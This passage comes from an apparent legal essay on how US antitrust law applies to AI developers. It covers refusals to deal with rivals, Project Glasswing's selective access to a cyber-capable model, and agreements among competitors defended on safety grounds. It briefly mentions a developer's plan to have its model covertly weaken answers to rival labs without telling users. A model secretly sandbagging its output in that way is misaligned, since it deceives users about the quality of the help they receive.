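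*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) is the case plaintiffs cite most. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, Highlands. The larger company demanded more of the revenue and ended the arrangement when Highlands refused. It then would not sell Highlands its lift tickets even at the full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11%, and a jury awarded it $2.5 million before trebling. The Court upheld the award, stressing that the larger company had turned down ticket sales and annoyed its own customers, without a good business reason, to weaken a smaller rival.

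In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Court described *Aspen* as lying "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2. A customer of AT&T had complained that Verizon, which owned the local telephone network, was slow to fill rivals' orders for access to it. Verizon sold them that access only because a 1996 statute required it. The Court refused to add an antitrust duty on top of the statute and gave general reasons for caution about forced sharing: it may make both sides less willing to invest, it requires judges to set prices and terms, which they do badly, and it may help competitors collude by making them negotiate with each other.

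Lower courts have since turned the difference between *Aspen* and *Trinko* into a test. The best-known version comes from *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge. Before releasing Windows 95, Microsoft let outside developers use certain features of it, then withdrew them. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, said that this had delayed its new version and helped Microsoft's Office. The court required proof that the monopolist had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable course of dealing, and that it had sacrificed short-term profit in a way that made sense only because it would harm competition. Novell failed to prove the second because Microsoft expected to earn more from Office immediately, and an intention to beat Novell was not enough.

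The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also requires that the defendant already sell the product to similar customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would most likely face this version of the test because they all have their headquarters in California.

Suppose that Alder has 75% of its market and that Dogwood has bought access from it for two years at the list price. Dogwood can show a voluntary course of dealing, and Alder sells the same access to thousands of others. To win, Dogwood would also have to show that Alder lost money on the refusal and could hope to recover it only by getting rid of a rival. Dogwood pays $2 million a month and costs $1.2 million to serve, so cutting it off would by itself cost Alder $800,000 a month. But if Alder's data centers are full and another customer is waiting to pay the same price, Alder loses nothing. If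 Alder has spare capacity, but enough of Dogwood's users move to Alder's own coding tool to bring in $1 million a month in profit, Alder is $200,000 a month better off from the first month. Alder has not lost money on either set of facts, so Dogwood loses its case.

Oddly, under the test, a monopolist is safer from liability the sooner an exclusion becomes profitable, and a developer that sells both a model and a tool built on it will often profit immediately from excluding a rival. The federal appeals court in Chicago was more generous to a plaintiff in 2020, when it revived a suit against Comcast by an advertising company that Comcast had shut out of a system for selling local cable advertisements. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case, so the appeals courts still differ.

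Windsurf would first have had trouble proving monopoly power. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic took 40% of business spending on access to models in 2025, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Few courts would find monopoly power at a 40% share. Menlo put Anthropic's share of spending on models for coding at 54%, so Windsurf's lawyers would have argued that coding models are a separate market, as Dogwood's would. Even then, Windsurf could still sell its users other companies' models. Anthropic's first stated reason, scarce capacity, is also close to a complete defense under *Novell* if true. Kaplan's remark was less helpful to Anthropic, because refusing to sell to a rival at the price everyone else pays was part of what troubled the Court in *Aspen*.

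An AI company that wanted Fable 5 for its own frontier research would have a weaker claim than Windsurf, whatever Anthropic's market share. Anthropic's terms already prohibited that use before Fable 5 existed, so there was no earlier course of dealing to end. The company would also still have access to Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic had offered the public before Fable 5.

The covert version would have been riskier for a monopolist than an open refusal to sell, because a court could treat hidden sabotage of a rival's research as deception, without asking whether there was a duty to deal. In the government's case against Microsoft, the appeals court held in 2001 that the company had violated section 2 partly by deceiving software developers. Microsoft had let them believe that its tools produced programs that would run on any system, when the programs ran properly only on Windows. Anthropic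 would have answered that it had announced the practice, though the announcement was on one page among 319, and no individual user could tell when it was happening.

### Rules against competing apps

The closest precedent for the bans on building competing models is *New York v. Meta* (2023). Facebook let outside apps connect to its network, but for several years it forbade them to copy its core functions, and it cut off some that did. New York and more than forty other states sued, arguing among other things that Facebook had offered access on an anticompetitive condition, as the newspaper in *Lorain Journal* had. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal. Facebook's condition barred developers only from using its platform to copy its own product, and they remained free to work with its rivals and to build whatever they liked elsewhere.

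A clause that forbids customers to train a rival model on Claude's output fits that description well, as would Google's and OpenAI's clauses. The similarity of the three clauses does not make them unlawful, because parallel conduct is not proof of an agreement. The position would change if a dominant developer forbade its customers to build any competing model, even one made without using the developer's own. That would restrict what customers did with other suppliers and their own staff, and a court would probably treat it like the newspaper's condition.

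Anthropic's reason for cutting off Windsurf falls somewhere between the two, since Windsurf had not copied Claude but was about to join a rival. If Alder had 75% of the market and made it known that any start-up selling itself to Birch would lose access, Birch would find it harder to buy companies that depend on Alder's model, and start-ups would hesitate to talk to Birch. *Meta* would offer Alder less protection there, because Alder would be penalizing a choice the customer had made outside Alder's platform.

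### Real safety reasons and invented ones

*Epic Games v. Apple* (2023) is the leading recent example of a court accepting security as a legitimate reason to shut out a rival. Apple lets iPhone users install apps only from its own store, where its employees review each app. Epic, which makes Fortnite, wanted to open a competing store. The Ninth Circuit agreed with Epic that the restriction had harmed competition but accepted Apple's explanation that it protected users' security and privacy. Some people buy an iPhone because it is more closely guarded than an Android phone, so the restriction gave buyers a choice between two kinds of product. Epic proposed lighter checks, like those Apple uses on its Macs, but could not show that they would work nearly as well without costing much more.

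The court accepted security as a justification because Apple's customers wanted it. An AI developer can make the same argument when it cuts off a rival that is attacking its systems or extracting its models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic's safety reason for the June 2026 safeguards is different. A company that uses Claude to write advertisements doesn't get a better product because Anthropic has slowed down another laboratory. Any benefit would go to the public and would come from competitors developing powerful AI more slowly. Courts applying the Sherman Act have rarely counted less competition as a benefit, even for a good cause.

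The commercial reason, which critics found distasteful, is therefore probably the stronger one in court. The Supreme Court's first concern in *Trinko* was that companies would invest less if they had to share the results with rivals. Mowshowitz (2026) reached a similar view without relying on the law in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release. He thought Anthropic could legitimately stop others from using its models to develop frontier models, even if its motives were partly competitive.

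A developer that relies on a safety reason must also show that it is the real one. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), Kodak had stopped selling spare parts for its copiers to independent repair companies, which were undercutting its own repair service. It said that it was protecting the quality of repairs, controlling inventory costs and preventing the independents from profiting from its investment. The Supreme Court held that a jury could find these reasons to be pretexts. There was evidence that the independents did good work and that some customers preferred them. Kodak also let customers repair their own machines, which was inconsistent with its stated concern about bad repairs. At the later trial, Kodak added that it was protecting its patents, but its parts manager testified that he had not thought about patents when the policy began. Kodak lost, and the Ninth Circuit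 upheld most of the verdict in 1997. That ruling also gives developers some protection, because under it courts presume that a company's wish to keep its patented or copyrighted work to itself is a valid reason unless the plaintiff proves otherwise.

If Anthropic were a monopolist, its rivals would find the same kind of inconsistency in its documents. One section of the system card calls the first version "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, defines the blocked category as requests that could help develop "competing AI models", and does not mention danger. Anthropic has verification programs through which legitimate cybersecurity and biology researchers can apply for fuller access, but it lists none for AI developers. If Anthropic were worried only about developers without adequate safeguards, one would expect it to give careful developers a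 way to prove themselves.

In its defense, Anthropic could point out that it published its worry about speeding up other developers in a risk report in February 2026, four months before the release, so it did not invent the reason afterwards, as Kodak seems to have done. The restriction is also narrow and left most AI research alone. The lack of a verification program may mean only that safe frontier development is harder to certify than a hospital's laboratory. A jury could decide either way, but with Anthropic's present market share, the case is unlikely to reach one.

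### Proposals for a duty of neutrality

Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Rajan, a doctoral and law student at Yale, think the law should apply before a developer has a monopoly. Their draft statute would forbid developers to discriminate unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed or access, including in favor of their own products. They took the wording from the Communications Act of 1934, which imposed a similar duty on telephone companies. The draft would also ban fees for switching to another model. A developer could not use private business information from a customer's app to compete with that app, or favor its affiliates when computing power is short.

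The authors say that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under this rule. Anthropic would reply that a customer about to belong to OpenAI was not in the same situation as other customers, and the draft does not settle that. Its exceptions for security would probably not cover the June 2026 safeguards. They allow a developer to refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls, or that appear on government sanctions and security lists, and they are meant to let it act against fraud, crime and security incidents. An American competitor with poor safety practices is none of these. (One exception also needs redrafting. Read literally, it says that developers are not required to guard against fraud, when the authors plainly mean that they are allowed to.)

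The rule would apply to any company offering a foundation model, so even a developer with 1% of the market would have to justify turning away a competitor. That is a large change from the Sherman Act, and the strongest objections to it are in *Trinko*. An official would have to decide whether a price or delay was reasonable, in an industry where both change every few months. Developers might also release their best models later, or only inside their own products, if they had to sell them to rivals on equal terms.

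There is also some evidence that customers can protect themselves. Brookings points out that a refusal hurts a rival badly only when the rival has no other supplier, and that app makers could switch between several equally capable American models or use cheap Chinese ones. OpenAI's share of business spending fell from half to 27% in two years, which does not look like an entrenched monopoly. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of short monopolies can still put app makers at substantial risk, because a brief lead in a fast-changing industry can grow into lasting control of the market. Brookings supports a neutrality rule despite its own evidence, but it thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one and current antitrust law is unlikely to help.

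Courts sometimes order a company to serve its rivals, but only after finding that it broke the law. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order requiring Google to carry competing app stores inside its own, after a jury found against it in another suit by Epic. Google could still screen those stores for security, but it had to prove that its requirements were strictly necessary. Google and Epic later settled and asked the judge to modify the order. In September 2025 a judge in Washington ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, provided that they met data security standards and posed no risk to national security. Both orders suggest that a duty to supply can leave room for safety, as long as someone other than the supplier decides what safety requires. European law imposes wider duties on dominant companies, and these don't depend on a court first ordering a remedy.

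### State law

A rival with a weak federal case may have a stronger one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that conduct towards a competitor is unfair if it threatens an early-stage violation of the antitrust laws, violates their policy or spirit, or otherwise significantly harms competition. Epic lost all of its federal antitrust claims against Apple but won under this statute, obtaining a nationwide order that required Apple to let apps tell users about cheaper ways to pay. Apple then charged a commission of up to 27% on those outside payments, and in 2025 the trial judge held it in contempt.

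Apple argued that conduct which survives the Sherman Act cannot be unfair under California's unfair competition law. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because Epic's federal claims had failed for lack of proof, not because any rule declared Apple's conduct lawful. In 2001 a California appeals court held that a refusal protected by *Colgate* cannot be unfair under the state law, so a developer without monopoly power that simply refuses to deal with a rival might be safe in California too. But a rival that loses in federal court only because it could not prove the boundaries of the market might still win an order under the California law. It could not collect damages, because that law allows only court orders and the return of money.

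The word "fraudulent" is broader still, because it covers practices likely to deceive the public even if they don't harm competition. Anthropic's original plan to weaken answers without telling the user would have been an obvious target for such a claim, and its switch to visible refusals removed most of that risk.

A state could also pass its own neutrality law. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the precedent of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. California adopted such a rule in 2018, after federal regulators repealed theirs. Providers sued, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law.

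## Project Glasswing: a model offered only to selected companies

Anthropic had earlier shut out Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI one at a time. In April 2026 it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from almost everyone, saying the model was dangerously good at breaking into computers. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to about 50 organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in software. Many of the chosen companies compete with companies that were left out. If they helped decide who was left out, the program could be an illegal group boycott, an issue the earlier refusals did not raise.

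### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws previously unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. A model that finds such flaws can also write the code to exploit them, so Anthropic planned no general release. It named eleven partners. Three of them, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, run the largest cloud platforms, and two, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, sell security software. The others were Apple, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain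 critical software to the project. The named partners did not include OpenAI, Meta, Oracle, or most banks and smaller security companies.

Participants could use the model only for defensive work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million returned. The partners were to share information and good practice with one another as far as they could, but their agreements with Anthropic also contained confidentiality terms. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the partners had asked for these terms because they feared becoming targets for attackers. In May Anthropic loosened the terms to let partners share findings with outside companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press.

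Access expanded unevenly. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in late April the White House told Anthropic it opposed adding about 70 organizations. Officials worried about misuse, and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic said computing power was not a constraint. In late May the governor of the Bank of England said that British banks, which had been promised access earlier, still had none. On June 2 Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Later that month an export control order forced it to shut off Mythos 5, the preview's successor, for two weeks, until the Commerce Department cleared the model for roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

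Since October 6 any security team has been able to apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

| Tier | Who it is for | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, individual researchers | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations that attack systems, with permission, to test them | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
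| Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Anthropic moved Glasswing's existing members into the top tier. A bank or power company applying now would probably not reach that tier, because under the rules, running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access.

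OpenAI accepted applications to its program from the start. A week after Glasswing's launch, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In June it began letting approved security companies use a later model in products they sell. But OpenAI also selects who gets some models. In August it released GPT-5.6-Cyber to a group of trusted partners, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, while a tier called Daybreak Blue gave other approved defenders a general-purpose model with fewer restrictions.

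### Who chose the members

If Anthropic alone picked Glasswing's members, the program is a set of vertical deals between one supplier and many customers. An outsider's complaint would be that Anthropic had not offered it a contract, and under *Colgate* Anthropic may make that decision by itself unless it is trying to gain or keep a monopoly. If Anthropic promised one member that it would keep a competitor out, that would be an exclusive deal, which courts judge under the rule of reason. Anthropic's launch announcement contains no such promise.

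The members' role is less clear. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the June expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, the wider security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. That could mean only that the partners reported what they had learned. They may also have suggested new members, which would be harmless because it makes the group larger. But if CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with each other, could together veto a third security company, that would be what group boycott law exists to prevent. Nobody has published evidence that they could.

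The government clearly had a say. A company that Anthropic left out because officials objected would have a weak boycott claim, since no competitor made the decision. Even a partner that lobbied officials to keep a rival out would usually be safe, because the Supreme Court held in *Noerr*, a 1961 railroad case, that the Sherman Act does not apply to attempts to influence the government. But official approval would not protect an agreement among the partners themselves. In a 1940 case about oil companies fixing gasoline prices, the Court ruled that officials' knowledge and acquiescence were no defense.

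### The test for a group boycott

The Supreme Court took its strictest position in *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959). Klor's sold household appliances in San Francisco, next door to a branch of the Broadway-Hale department store chain. It alleged that Broadway-Hale had used its buying power to get ten national manufacturers and their distributors to stop supplying Klor's, or to supply it only on worse terms. The defendants replied that the public lost nothing, because hundreds of other shops sold appliances, some within a few blocks. The Court rejected this defense and held that the agreement, if proven, was illegal even though the victim was one small shop whose failure would hardly affect the economy.

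*Associated Press v. United States* (1945) is closer to Glasswing, because it concerned membership in a group that shared something valuable. The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that pooled their news. Its bylaws forbade members to sell that news to outsiders and let a member make it very hard for a competing paper in the same city to join. Unless the member waived its objection, the applicant needed a majority vote of all members and had to pay 10% of everything the AP had collected from the applicant's local competitors since 1900. The Court held that the bylaws were illegal, even though other news agencies existed and some papers managed without the AP. The AP did not have to admit everyone and could still set conditions for membership, but it could not consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member.

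The Court was more cautious in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers owned a cooperative that bought stock in bulk and paid its profits back to members as rebates. The members expelled Pacific, which also ran a wholesale business, without a hearing. Pacific said they had punished it for competing as a wholesaler, while the cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific could still buy from the warehouse at the same prices but lost about $10,000 in rebates. The Court refused to condemn the expulsion per se and held that the lack of a hearing made no difference. It reasoned that a buying cooperative usually makes small shops more efficient and needs some rules about members. The per se rule would apply only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed to compete.

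The Court later held in *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) that the per se rule for boycotts covers only agreements among direct competitors. In that case, a telephone company had switched contractors, allegedly for corrupt reasons. The Court said the rule applied in *Klor's* because the appliance makers had agreed with one another as well as with the store.

A plaintiff that wants the per se rule today therefore has to prove that competitors agreed to exclude it. Usually it must also prove that those competitors dominate the market or control something it needs to compete. Even then, a court may apply the rule of reason if the defendants can plausibly argue that the arrangement makes the market work better.

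Suppose Alder offers a security model to Elm and Fir, two large security companies, but not to Hazel, a small one. If Elm asks Alder to leave Hazel out and Alder agrees, the rule of reason applies because the agreement is between a buyer and a seller. If Elm and Fir each say they will join only if Hazel is left out, and each knows the other has said so, a court could find that the two have agreed with each other through Alder. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a finding of that kind against Toys "R" Us in 2000. The retailer had persuaded toy makers not to sell certain toys to warehouse clubs, and each maker had agreed on the understanding that its competitors would do the same.

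### Singh's argument

Madhavi Singh, writing soon after the launch in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, warned that Glasswing risks violating section 1. She calls it "clearly" a concerted action and objects that 40 powerful companies exchange technical data in private, which may lead them to align their behavior in the market. She also objects that members can secure their products before their rivals can, so the program might count as a concerted refusal to deal and be illegal per se. She suspects that the danger may be exaggerated, and recalls that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous in 2019 but the large-scale harms it feared did not follow.

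Singh's claim that Glasswing is concerted action is only partly right. Every member has an agreement with Anthropic, and the members have agreed to share information with one another, but neither agreement is a decision by the members to exclude anybody. After *NYNEX*, a plaintiff has to show an agreement among competitors about the exclusion itself, and she offers no evidence of one.

Her first example of an injured rival is also weak. She writes that Google could secure its browser while its competitors could not. But Mozilla, whose Firefox browser competes with Google's Chrome, also had early access to Mythos Preview, and TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that one April release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws found with the model. Several smaller browsers are built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, so they also get Google's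 repairs to that code.

Security companies are a better example. CrowdStrike received access and smaller competitors did not, and the head start had some value even if the model found no flaws. One CrowdStrike executive told Reuters that his team had to build a methodology before it could use the model effectively. A rival given access months later would have to learn how to use the model while CrowdStrike was already selling its experience to customers.

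A plaintiff would find it harder to show that security companies could not compete without Mythos Preview. Companies left out of Glasswing could apply for OpenAI's model a week after the launch, and from June approved ones could build OpenAI's technology into their own products. The governor of the Bank of England, who wanted British banks to get Mythos, also said that it "isn't the only model out there". The plaintiff would need engineers to testify that the alternatives were much worse. In *Associated Press*, the Court ruled against the bylaws even though other news agencies existed, but those were written rules that gave members power over their competitors' applications.

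Singh's worry about information sharing would be stronger if the members were exchanging prices or product plans, but details of software flaws reveal little about either. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protected companies from antitrust liability for exchanging such information, though not for boycotts. It first expired in 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods. The confidentiality terms deserve more attention than the sharing. The AP's members could not pass news to outsiders, and until May, contracts limited what Glasswing's members could tell other companies. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* noted that smaller banks depended on members such as JPMorganChase to warn them about flaws in shared software. If the partners had jointly asked for the terms to keep such warnings from competitors, that would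 be the most damaging fact in the case. The reason they gave was ordinary caution, since attackers can exploit a published flaw until someone fixes it.

### How far the security reason goes

Anthropic and its partners have a good security argument against applying the per se rule. Anthropic says it would not have released the model generally in April, so without the program the model might have had no customers instead of 50. If so, the program increased output. The members also used the model for its stated purpose, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That makes it difficult to dismiss the danger as marketing, even if that was true of GPT-2.

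Safety is a better reason for keeping the group small than for choosing any particular members. Each additional user is another way for the model to leak. On the day Anthropic announced the program, a few people in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission. The risk of leaks is a reason to turn away a company with weak security, but not a company that competes with CrowdStrike. The AP's members could have made much the same distinction in their bylaws. When competitors agree to exclude someone, the Supreme Court has also refused to accept public safety alone as a defense.

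Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff could also argue that OpenAI's program was a less restrictive way to get the same protection. OpenAI could check thousands of applicants in April, while Anthropic took six months to open applications for Mythos. Anthropic would answer that its model was more dangerous, its safeguards were not ready, and it needed time to build products that did not let customers instruct the model directly. It explained in August that the worst misuse happens when someone can give a model instructions directly, and that a customer who receives only a finished patch poses much less risk. A court would probably accept this answer if the engineering records supported it.

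### The facts that would decide a case

The most important evidence is who wrote the list of members, which Anthropic's emails would show. The membership criteria matter next. In April they required little more than building or maintaining critical software. In June Anthropic explained that for most new partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and that each would have to meet its security requirements first. Since October it has published the evidence applicants need, including the certifications their testers should hold. Vague criteria are not illegal, as Pacific's expulsion without a hearing shows. But they make it easier for a jury to believe that a competitor's objection was the real reason for a refusal, particularly if the company met every standard Anthropic later published.

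The short period of exclusivity favors Anthropic. General applications for Mythos-class models opened after six months, and some federal courts presume that even an exclusive contract is lawful if the buyer can end it within a year. Prices have also fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what members of the original program were to pay. A plaintiff trying to prove that the program raised prices or reduced output would have to explain that drop. The plaintiff might reply that six months is a long time in computer security, where a customer who suffers a break-in may change suppliers permanently.

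Limits on commercial use could matter more than either, because a security company that uses Mythos to improve a product can gain customers, while a bank that uses it to repair its own systems only becomes safer. The October rules allow internal use only, unless Anthropic separately approves each service or product, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Singh wants the Justice Department to examine such limits in advance through a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. In August Anthropic announced that it was working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their security products, and invited other companies to register their interest. If Anthropic approves the partners and the other companies at the same speed and on the same terms, outsiders will have little basis for complaint. If the founding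 partners' products reach customers months earlier, a smaller competitor could calculate its lost sales, but it would still have to prove that the partners helped cause the delay.

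## The engineers' bidding ban: safety as a defence for an agreement

If Project Glasswing's security companies had agreed to keep a competitor out, they could not have defended the agreement simply by proving that it made the public safer. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a case about engineers who refused to compete on price. Courts have since applied the ruling to dentists and doctors, and it is the main obstacle for AI developers that want to agree on safety limits.

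### The rule against bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consultants who designed bridges, office buildings and factories for a fee. From 1964 the society's code of ethics forbade members to give a client any price until the client had chosen an engineer. The client was supposed to pick someone by reputation and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the client could drop that engineer and negotiate with another. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, members had to withdraw from the job.

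When the federal government sued in 1972, the Society admitted the rule and argued that it protected the public. An economical design takes more testing and calculation than a wasteful one, it said, so an engineer who won a job with a low bid would be tempted to skimp on that work. The client would then pay too much for the building, which might even be dangerous. The argument had some merit, because engineers' fees were only about 5% of construction costs. On a $10 million building, a client who cut the fee by a fifth would save $100,000, but a careless design that cost 2% more to build would lose $200,000.

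The trial judge made no findings on whether bidding had ever led to bad engineering, and the Supreme Court agreed that none were needed. Justice John Paul Stevens explained that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not allow every reasonable argument for a restraint, only arguments about its effect on competition. The Society's defense in effect conceded that the ban harmed competition. The Society argued that low fees tempted engineers to cut corners, so the ban could protect buildings only if it kept fees up. Any evidence that it made buildings safer would also have been evidence that it suppressed price competition. Stevens called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

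He accepted that competition might sometimes lead a supplier to sell something defective. But Congress had decided that competition generally gives buyers better goods as well as lower prices, and he counted safety and durability among the improvements. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all injure people, so an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the statute. An industry that believes competition does not suit it has to ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers have done.

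Under the Court's ruling, a client may still hire on reputation, and an individual engineer may still refuse to name a price before understanding the job. The Society relied heavily on the fact that Congress had told federal agencies to hire engineers by roughly the Society's method. The Court answered that one buyer's decision not to seek bids does not entitle the sellers to impose that decision on every other buyer.

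Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed that the rule was illegal but thought Stevens had gone further than necessary. A medical association that sets minimum standards for certification may reduce the number of doctors, and Blackmun did not want to condemn such standards in advance. He would have left open whether courts could ever count benefits other than competition when they judge a profession's rules. He thought the engineers' rule failed even judged by its own purpose, because it stopped a client from describing a project in full to several engineers and asking each for a price.

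### Dentists and doctors

Eight years later the Court applied the same reasoning to an agreement that did not mention price. Dental insurers in Indiana paid only for the cheapest adequate treatment, and they asked dentists for X-rays so they could check what was adequate. The Indiana Federation of Dentists forbade its members to send them. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. Insurers there had to send someone to the dentist's office to check or have the patient examined separately, which cost much more than reviewing X-rays.

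In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a dentists' group defended its members' agreement to withhold X-rays from insurers as a way to protect patients. It argued that X-rays alone are a poor basis for a diagnosis, so insurers who relied on them would refuse to pay for treatment that people needed. A unanimous U.S. Supreme Court rejected this as another form of the engineers' argument that sellers should withhold information because customers would use it to make dangerous choices. The federation had also failed to show that any patient had been harmed. Insurers' clerks could only pick out claims for review, and licensed dentists made the recommendations. The FTC did not even have to prove that dental bills had risen, because an effective agreement to withhold information that buyers want is likely enough to disrupt the market.

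The federation also claimed that the clerks who looked at X-rays were practicing dentistry illegally, an argument that matters a good deal for AI. The FTC found no basis for this in Indiana law, and the Court added that even if the practice were unlawful, that alone would not justify collusion among competitors to stop it.

Doctors got a more sympathetic hearing in court, at least at first. In 1963 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Committee on Quackery to get rid of chiropractic, the treatment of back pain and other complaints by manipulating the spine. The AMA's code of ethics already barred doctors from associating with "unscientific practitioners", and in 1966 the AMA declared chiropractic an unscientific cult, so doctors could not refer patients to chiropractors, accept patients from them or teach them. Chiropractors who could not use hospital X-ray departments had to buy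 their own machines.

Four chiropractors sued in 1976, and a jury found for the AMA. The federal appeals court in Chicago ordered a new trial in 1983 because the jurors had been allowed to consider factors other than competition. But the court also created an exception, which it called the patient care defense. The AMA could win if it proved that it was genuinely concerned about scientific method in treating patients, that this concern was objectively reasonable, that the concern was the main motive for the boycott, and that no measure less restrictive of competition would have addressed it.

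The AMA proved its sincerity and its motive but not the other two elements. Its own committee had seen evidence that chiropractors were better than doctors at treating some back injuries, and the association could not show that educating the public would have been inadequate. It also made an argument about competition. Its economist testified that patients cannot easily judge medical quality, so the boycott helped them by signaling which practitioners were scientific. He had neither done nor read any study of whether patients received this signal, and the trial judge dismissed the theory as speculation.

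In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), the Seventh Circuit upheld the judgment against the AMA. The court acknowledged that later Supreme Court decisions, including the one about the dentists, might have undermined the patient care defense, but it did not have to decide because the AMA had failed to meet it. It also declined to rule on whether chiropractic was scientific, though both sides invited it to. A developer that wanted to use this defense would therefore be relying on an exception that the Seventh Circuit created in the AMA's case and later doubted, and that did not save the AMA.

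### The one-eyed hockey player

Gregory Neeld lost an eye playing hockey. A National Hockey League bylaw barred one-eyed players, and Neeld sued, arguing that the teams had agreed to boycott him. He offered to wear a mask designed to protect his good eye. The Ninth Circuit's *Neeld v. National Hockey League* (1979) upheld the bylaw without a trial. Even a good mask would not remove the danger to other players on Neeld's blind side, and the league had reason to worry about being sued for their injuries. Neeld did not seriously claim that the teams had a commercial motive, and the court thought any effect on competition was minimal.

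The teams and the engineers both said that they were preventing injuries. The teams' bylaw kept a player who was blind in one eye off the ice, and it would have done so whatever happened to salaries or ticket prices. The engineers' rule, however, could prevent bad buildings only by stopping clients from comparing fees.

This suggests asking whether an agreement that competitors defend on safety grounds would still make somebody safer if it left prices, output and customers' choices unchanged. If so, the competitors can argue that it improves the product. If not, they are arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and a court will reject that argument.

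A restraint can also make a product possible. Hockey needs rules that every team accepts, including some about who may play. In 1978 the Supreme Court gave the example of an English case from 1711, in which the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. Without the promise, the bakery would have been worth much less to a buyer, and the owner might not have been able to sell it.

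*Neeld* is a limited precedent because the Ninth Circuit found almost no harm to competition, so it did not weigh a large harm against a large gain in safety. The court relied on a footnote in the engineers' case that approves marketing restraints related to a product's safety, but only if they have no anticompetitive effect and are reasonably connected to protecting the public or shielding the seller from liability.

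### Three agreements among developers

Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three invented developers, might make any of three agreements in the name of safety. The easiest to defend is an agreement to share test methods. Suppose each company needs three tests, of whether its model would help somebody make a biological weapon, a chemical weapon or a computer virus, and each test costs $4 million to build. If each company builds one test and shares it, each spends $4 million instead of $12 million and can compare its results with the others'. None of them has promised to sell less or charge more. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, has urged the antitrust agencies to confirm that they will ordinarily judge coordination on safety testing under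 the rule of reason.

The companies could still create antitrust problems with this agreement. If they also promised not to show customers their test results, because laypeople might misread them, they would be doing what the Indiana dentists did when they withheld X-rays. Test results can also reveal when a new model will be ready, and competitors who know each other's release dates can slow down without discussing it.

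An agreement to refuse customers who want help making a biological weapon is harder to judge, because it depends on whom the developers actually refuse. Suppose 5,000 legitimate researchers study dangerous viruses, and each of the three developers wrongly turns away 10% of them. If the developers make their mistakes independently, each refuses 500 researchers, but only about five are refused by all three, and the rest can still buy from at least one. If the developers instead agree that a refusal by one counts as a refusal by all, about 1,355 researchers lose access to every model. A vaccine company among them could show a real loss of choice, and the developers would have to explain why it would not have been enough to warn each other and let each company check the warning for itself.

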